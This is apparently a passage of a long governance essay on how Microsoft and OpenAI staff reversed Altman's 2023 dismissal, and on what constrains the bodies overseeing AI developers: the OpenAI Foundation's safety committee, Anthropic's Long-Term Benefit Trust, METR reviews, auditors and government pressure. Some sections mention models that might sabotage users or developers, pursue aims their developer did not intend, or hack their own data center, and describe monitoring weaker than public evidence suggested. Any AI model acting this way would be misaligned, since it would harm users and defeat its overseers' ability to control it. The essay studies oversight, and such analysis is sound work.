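- OpenAI's own staff and executives organized the petition.
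- Microsoft's views on the new board went through Altman and were not decisive.

But the CMA also wrote that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. The two points are consistent, because Microsoft could have been necessary to his return without having initiated it. The CMA could rule on control without determining how much Microsoft contributed to the reversal.

Evidence from the trial makes Microsoft's role look slightly larger. Altman's texts indicate that Nadella took part in the bargaining with D'Angelo on Sunday, and Murati testified that Nadella met with the board. The CMA had counted only a few direct contacts, all between one Microsoft executive and one director. The trial evidence may describe those same contacts, but even a few can matter a great deal on a board of four.

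Another explanation is that the employees were mainly protecting their own money and would have demanded Altman's return whatever Microsoft did. That fall OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion works out to about $33 million for each of 750 signatories, though senior people presumably held far more and many others much less.

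The timing partly fits this explanation, because employees were promising to resign before Microsoft had publicly offered them anything. But someone who only wanted to sell shares had little reason to threaten to wreck the company that issued them, unless the directors were likely to give in or someone else would cover the loss. People also gave other reasons. Murati testified that the board's process could not be trusted, and the letter accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission. Sutskever said he had not worried about losing his equity, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth.

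### What might have changed the outcome

Employees would have had places to go even without Microsoft's offer. Nadella worried that Altman would start a new company and that recruiters would hire away the rest, and Murati was afraid of losing researchers to Google's AI laboratory and to Musk. But employees who resigned would have given up unvested shares, which would keep their value if most colleagues stayed and be worth little if most left. Each new signature on the employees' letter therefore made the next one safer, and Microsoft's promise of jobs for everyone removed much of the risk of being among the few who left.

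Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave together and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. She had voted to dismiss him, so she had some reason to blame an outside force for the board's defeat. But the outside option principle also implies that Microsoft's offer mattered, because the company was preparing to match what OpenAI's employees already had.

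Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also changed what the directors could gain by holding out. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. The threat of collapse gave the directors little reason to give in if they thought a collapse might serve the mission. But Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could continue much of the same work in a company with no nonprofit board above it. This is probably what Toner meant when she said the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

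The order of events supports the same conclusion. The directors had faced the threat of resignations since Friday and still appointed Shear on Sunday. In texts that night, Altman asked Murati whether to send the board the staff letter, and she told him it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. The directors gave in within two days of Nadella's announcement. Without his offer, they could probably have held out longer, and Altman might have come back on weaker terms or ended up running a new company with part of the staff. The petition reached the board at almost the same time as the offer, so the dates alone cannot show which had more influence on the directors.

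Without the petition, Altman's return seems much less likely. Microsoft would have hired Altman, Brockman and whichever researchers followed them, while the directors kept the company, most of its staff and their new chief executive, Shear. Microsoft would still have needed OpenAI's models for its products, so it would have had a strong reason to work with him. Sutskever might not have changed sides either, since he feared OpenAI's destruction. Even after he did, the three outside directors could have outvoted him and kept refusing to reinstate Altman, but they gave in because they expected to be left with little of the company if they won.

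The petition and the offer influenced each other. Microsoft prepared its subsidiary because employees were already threatening to leave, and the employees cited Microsoft's offer in their letter. Estimating how much each contributed to the result would be guesswork, but Microsoft's offer seems to have made the employees' threat much more credible.

The directors had a 52-page memo but gave the public only one vague phrase to explain why they had dismissed Sam Altman. Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft's first concern had been whether there was fraud, a security problem or some other serious misconduct, and that he never got a clear answer. He attributed the dismissal to possible jealousy or miscommunication and called the board's handling of it "amateur city". He might have been much less willing to offer Altman a laboratory at Microsoft if he had read detailed accusations of lying from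 two of OpenAI's most senior people.

Murati mattered most here because she had supplied much of the evidence and the staff trusted her. Toner testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while the directors thought Murati's own support would do that. In Toner's words, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Because each side was waiting for the other to vouch for the decision, employees heard from neither and had little reason to think it was justified.

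Explaining the dismissal might not have been enough. The memo depended heavily on Murati's account, and she said in her deposition that her concerns were "completely management related". Many employees would not have thought that a good reason for a sudden dismissal. Altman could also have disputed the details in public. The directors would have had a better chance if they had won over Murati and other senior staff before the vote, but that would have increased the risk of Altman finding out. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

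### The 2026 verdict

Musk sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had waited too long to sue, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day.

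The jury found that Musk had filed both claims against OpenAI too late, so it never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge dismissed that claim too. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Microsoft welcomed the decision to reject the claims "as untimely". DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal and that Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal might be difficult because the timing of the suit was a question of fact.

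A finding that someone sued too late depends on what he knew and when, so the jurors could reach it without deciding whether Microsoft had pressed the board to take Altman back or vetoed anyone as a director. A verdict on the merits would not have settled how much influence Microsoft had either, because aiding and abetting means knowingly helping someone else break a legal duty. Microsoft could have swayed the directors in November 2023 without doing that. It could also have helped OpenAI break a promise to its donors in 2019 and had no influence over the board four years later.

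The testimony is therefore more useful than the verdict for judging Microsoft's influence, but nearly every witness had something at stake. Nadella was defending his company against a $150 billion claim, and Toner was defending her vote. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. The text messages are better evidence because they predate the litigation, though Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits the public has seen.

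## Limits on the design of oversight bodies for advanced AI

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last. Other oversight bodies could fail in the same way. An oversight body is a board, trust, committee, auditor or evaluator whose job is to check a developer's decisions on safety or mission. Four questions bring out most of its weak points:

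- What can it learn without management's help?
- Could the company survive if it used its power?
- Who could punish it by leaving?
- Who would enforce its rights if the company ignored them?

Two bodies hold legal power over the board of a leading developer. They stood as follows in late 2026:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
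| Direct power to stop a model's release | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
| Financial stake in the company | 26% | None |
| Who could end its powers | Its own board, by giving them up | A large enough majority of stockholders |
| Outsiders who can enforce the arrangement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Some long-standing stockholders |

### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that dismissed Altman now goes by the name OpenAI Foundation. Its control of the for-profit company does not come from its 26% stake. It comes from special shares, Class N, which give the Foundation alone the power to appoint the company's directors. (At Anthropic, confusingly, Class N shares are the ones without votes.)

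The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but both agreed not to object in return for commitments. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring counted 20 commitments and called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though they still thought it contrary to the charity's mission.

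The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or creates new shares that can elect directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests, a condition that Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, also lists. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

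The committee's power to hold back a model is much easier to use than the board's power to fire the chief executive, which it used in 2023. If the committee holds back a model for two months, the chief executive keeps his job, employees keep their shares and the existing products go on selling. Few people would resign, and the company would survive. A long halt would be harder to sustain, because customers could move to a competitor's newer model and researchers might follow.

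The committee is weaker on information. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and he receives everything the directors receive, including any further safety information. Most of this information originates with management. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the internal group misses a danger, the committee has no obvious reason to step in. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over a release, but the company's staff have much of the real authority.

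The memorandum offers a way around this. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore run its own tests. In September 2026 it was joined by Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's AI testing center and knows what to ask for. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

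Enforcing the committee's rights could be awkward because they rest on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and many people are directors of both. The Foundation might have to sue a company that its own directors help to run. The memorandum addresses this by requiring yearly training on directors' duties and at least one director besides Kolter who serves only the Foundation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company's value.

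California's attorney general can go to court if the Foundation breaks its commitments under the memorandum. The memorandum names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its shares, and can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. But these protections mostly concern large transactions. OpenAI has to give notice if the committee's authority changes materially, but not if the committee approves a risky model or never asks for the test results.

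California also has something to lose if OpenAI moves, and because the company could move, it has some leverage over the official who supervises it. The memorandum opens by noting the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there.

The company must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Almost a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still setting out what OpenAI should include in a forthcoming report so that the public and the attorneys general could judge how well it had kept its commitments.

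### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up the Trust because they thought a public benefit corporation was too weak on its own. Anthropic explained that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but makes them accountable only to stockholders. The Trust is supposed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In October 2026 it had four: Neil Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment shortly before the stock market listing.

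The Trust's special share, Class T, lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). That is enough to elect the other three directors.

The Trust has a majority of four seats out of seven only while all four are filled. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the Trust's appointees a majority for the first time. One of those appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this left three directors on each side, and that Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in late October,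 days after Anthropic had filed its prospectus.

The Trust's control over one of the four seats, the "designated" seat, is also limited. If the Trust names someone to that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026, in Chinese), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. Most listed companies must fill that committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

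The Trust can therefore fill three seats freely, the founders can fill three, and the employees may decide the seventh. The Trust would probably need the employees' support to replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went further and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The employee vote weakens the Trust, but it also gives trustees a way to find out what the staff think before anyone resigns, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. In Hirschman's terms, employees get a voice and have less need to threaten exit. A trustee who lost the vote would lose one seat, a much smaller loss than OpenAI's directors risked when they nearly lost the company. But the vote comes late in a dispute, and employees who own shares may favor the side that looks better for the share price.

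Stockholders can also change the Trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the Trust's terms, describes three ways to amend them. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could do so until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also act without the trustees, and the majority required grows over time. The article calls this last route a failsafe against the trustees.

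If the founders' Class F share counts in such a vote, outside investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders would need about half of everyone else's votes (24.9 of the remaining 49.9 points) if the threshold were 75%, and 70% of them if it were 85%. The Trust is then well protected against investors who want faster profits, but much less so against founders who have investors' support, and founders are the people most likely to be running the company when the Trust objects to something.

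Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Trust has to work through the directors it chooses. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before taking a few actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two Trust appointees, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Neither is an AI researcher, and Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule that the decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board.

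Anthropic could afford to hold back one model for a few months, but not to stop growing for years. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner reported that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, mostly from models already on sale. But Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy compute at about $800 billion. If those were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $1.5 billion a week whether or not Anthropic released anything.

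Nobody outside the company and its investors has clear standing to enforce the Trust's purpose. The Trust's drafters gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public interest, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The trustees could presumably go to court over their own right to elect directors, but a member of the public could not sue the trustees for neglecting their duties.

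A Delaware ruling of July 2026 makes such suits harder to win. Stockholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, sued after two of its largest lenders gained control of it through a financing deal. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the case because the stockholders had not overcome the law's protection for directors who make informed, disinterested decisions. The judge also held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek the highest price when they sell the company. The ruling helps a board that gives in to a lender as much as one that turns down money for the sake of safety.

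### Reviewers who depend on access

Outside evaluators have no votes and no contractual right to stop anything. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and assesses developers' safety claims. It depends on developers for access to models, staff and documents.

Anthropic has given METR more access with each kind of review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) next reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

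In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic report which argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. After reading the section and unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and promised a further update if the published changes affected its opinion. METR had some influence, since Anthropic was ready to revise its report, but METR kept its main criticism after seeing the planned changes.

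The most important review so far concerns the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to July 15 that raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

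METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this judgment because they can't see the examples, and METR can't describe them without breaking the terms of its access.

If Anthropic ignored the review, METR could publish more criticism, refuse to take part next time, or explain its concerns to officials and journalists. It could not delay a model or make Anthropic hand over another document. Refusing to take part is a weak threat because it would hurt METR at least as much as Anthropic, since METR would lose its best source of information. Most of METR's influence comes from Anthropic's wish for a good reputation with customers, employees and governments. This gives METR real influence over a company that advertises its caution, but it would have less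 over a developer that never asked for a review.

An evaluator also sees only the part of the company it has agreed to examine. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. For eleven months from May 2025, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports 133 million such conversations. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk twice during those months, but biological weapons were outside the scope of both reviews. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in the August report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company for disclosing things it did not have to.

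Evaluators can reduce their dependence on any one developer by reviewing several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A refusal to join the next round would be much more noticeable than a refusal of a private review. METR also stated in the report that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether a redaction matters without revealing a trade secret.

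Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure.

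Unlike METR, an auditor is a business that wants to keep its clients. The company it audits hires it, pays it and can replace it. A strict auditor may lose the contract, and other developers may hear why. The White House commitments are voluntary, but officials will presumably notice if a company's auditor resigns, which gives the auditor more leverage than METR has. How much more will depend on whether the auditor has to explain its resignation publicly.

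### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

Informal pressure can come from a party that also holds legal power, such as the US government. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so on paper a developer could refuse.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

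Like a lender whose borrower has broken a covenant, the government can get concessions in return for not using a legal right. The right concerns exports, but the concessions are early access to models and a say over domestic release dates. After June 12 the government did not have to threaten anyone, because every developer knew what might happen to a model that officials had not seen. The quick results suggest that companies did not think they could safely refuse its requests.

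This arrangement deals well with the problems that trouble a board or trust. Anthropic's staff had no chief executive to rally around and no directors to remove, and they could not escape the order by moving to another American developer. The company also survived, and its revenue in the quarter that began the day the models came back was 45% higher than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing but blamed factors other than the order, such as stronger competing models. Nineteen days is a short test, but it is the best evidence available that a leading developer can withstand an order to stop.

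The framework is weak on accountability. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so outsiders cannot tell which models officials have delayed or what they looked for. Officials could also use the same leverage for purposes unrelated to safety. Anthropic had already clashed with the Defense Department that year and could hardly treat a request for voluntary access as a separate matter. Informal pressure also leaves courts little to review. Anthropic could challenge the supply chain designation because it was a formal act, but a company that agrees to wait a few weeks has no such act to challenge.

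### What the proposed remedies would fix

Independent funding is the standard remedy when auditors depend on their clients for money. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and checked a sample of their work. The economists found in 2013 that these auditors reported much more truthfully and that the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that independent funding alone would have been enough.

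A pool of this kind would suit the auditors due in December. Developers would pay in, and someone else would choose who audits whom. It would do less for METR, which has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. METR needs access more than money, and developers can still refuse access to a well-funded evaluator. The pool would also be hard to apply to the OpenAI Foundation, whose money is mostly OpenAI shares. The Foundation could depend less on the company's success by selling some shares and investing elsewhere, but its special shares give it control whatever it sells.

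Using several compute suppliers, as Anthropic already does, prevents any one of them from deciding a dispute inside the company, as OpenAI's directors may have feared Microsoft could in 2023. But this does more to protect the company from its suppliers than to protect the overseers from the company. Having more suppliers with large contracts also means that more businesses lose money when a model is late, and several of Anthropic's suppliers own its shares. A board that expects to call a halt someday would do better to look at whether the contracts let the developer postpone payments or resell capacity it does not need, since those terms make a pause cheaper and reduce the pressure to release.

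Continuity plans would have helped OpenAI's directors the most. Their interim chief executive lasted two days. A plan could name a successor who has agreed to serve and set out who will call the main suppliers and customers, what to tell staff in the first hour, and how to protect the shares of employees who stay. Large American banks must write a similar plan, known as a living will, for their own failure.

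A board that starts planning to replace its chief executive in the week it loses confidence in them will probably give itself away, as Sutskever feared. If the board reviews its plan every year, whoever is in charge, the preparation reveals nothing. But a plan can't make staff trust a new chief executive or stop another company from offering every employee a job, as Microsoft did.

A duty to publish reasons would address the silence that lost OpenAI's directors support. The directors would have had to consider before the vote whether they could defend their reasons in public, and employees and Microsoft would have known what the dispute was about. Directors stay silent partly because they fear defamation suits or harm to the company, so the duty would work better if the law protected statements made in good faith.

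The same duty could apply to decisions that cause no crisis. The Safety and Security Committee could publish how often it asked for changes, how often the company withdrew a proposal first, and whether it ran any tests of its own. If it left out the withdrawn proposals, a record of unbroken approval would be as hard to interpret as Microsoft's. Aprill complained that companies have to disclose too little for anyone to tell how well they are governed. Committee members could handle trade secrets as METR does, by stating whether anything they left out would change a reader's mind.

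An overseer depends less on management for information when staff can safely speak to it. OpenAI's outside directors, for example, relied on Sutskever and Murati for information. A 2025 California law protects employees who assess serious risks at large AI developers if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires the developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. Such a law can keep an employee from being fired, but it can't protect friendships or chances of promotion, and some researchers would rather change jobs than file a complaint.

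It also matters who receives a report, because a message to a company's internal channel may reach the managers it concerns. The trustees could hire one or two people of their own, whom Anthropic could not dismiss, to receive concerns and read the evaluations behind a release. This would cost little and improve the weakest part of the Trust's position without changing its legal powers.

Statutory backing addresses enforcement and removes the need for the company's consent. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, discusses requiring AI start-ups to set up a board committee on security and safety. Such a law would protect the committee from a founder who wanted to abolish it, though its members would still need information and have to fear resignations. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission itself demand access to a general-purpose model, fine its developer,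 and restrict or withdraw the model if it finds a serious risk.

A statute also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage because it binds every developer, whereas a committee that halts one company's model drives customers to its rivals. But legislators work slowly, governments want the industry's jobs, and a ministry with the power to stop a release can use it for favors. A good statute would therefore need published criteria, a deadline for officials to decide, and a court that can overrule them. None of these has appeared publicly in the American framework of 2026.

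### Enforceable rights or informal restraint

Some observers think that only enforceable rights will hold once a lot of money is at stake. Law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter examined companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Fortune described a record of three such companies, of which one had failed, one had already "melted down once", and the third was Anthropic. Fried also argued that OpenAI's restructuring had not solved the underlying problem.

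Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, was the failure among the three companies. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement gave an independent board responsibility for its social mission, while Unilever kept control of its finances and operations. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and the board sued. The board could go to court to defend its contract rights, but Unilever held the assets and could sell them first. The case supports the argument for stronger rights, but it also suggests that rights over a mission do little for a body that controls neither the money nor the managers. Three companies are far too few to show how often such guardians fail.

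Informal restraint can also fade. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse. By October 2026 it was expanding its work with the Pentagon, while the department was replacing Claude. The employees had gained no lasting right to block such work, so the company could change its mind once the protest was over and other companies were taking the business.

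One argument for relying on employee pressure is that Google's employees stopped a military contract within months without any legal right to do so, which few boards have done. Staff see more than directors do, and the company can't replace the best of them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated the board, which held the formal power, by threatening to leave, and on another issue they might use the same threat against a chief executive. Most of them own shares, however, so they are more likely to threaten to leave over a decision that endangers the company than over a profitable one that endangers people outside it.

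Customers can act quickly, and businesses that build on a model have good reason to avoid one that leaks data or gives dangerous advice. They have much less reason to pay for safety that protects other people. The customers who contacted Anthropic in early 2026 were worried about the government's disapproval, not about whether Claude was safe.

Insurers have supervised a dangerous technology before. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. Accidents were frequent enough for it to learn which boilers were dangerous, and small enough for it to pay the claims. AI developers offer insurers plenty of data on small harms but none on catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer owns. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies,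 which would remove their reason to inspect for the excluded risks.

Suppliers seem the least likely to restrain a developer. They could do it easily, since no model runs without their chips and data centers, but they earn more when a developer trains and sells more models. The influence that the CMA and the FTC found concerned products, rivals and revenue. A supplier might cut off a developer whose model was hacking its own data center, but it has little reason to object to a risk that falls on the public.

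A company's leaders can also hold back voluntarily. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, but on November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No oversight body is known to have asked for this. The delay shows that reputation and conviction can produce restraint, but the person who decided on it can also end it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because other developers were still working.

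If OpenAI's safety committee halted a model that Altman, the staff and the largest customers all wanted to release, the outcome would depend on whether enforceable rights or informal pressure mattered more. If only enforceable rights matter, the halt should hold, because a contract backs the committee and the attorneys general could go to court. If informal pressure matters more, the committee would probably find a reason to approve the release within a few weeks with minor changes, and the safety process would appear from the published record to have worked as intended.
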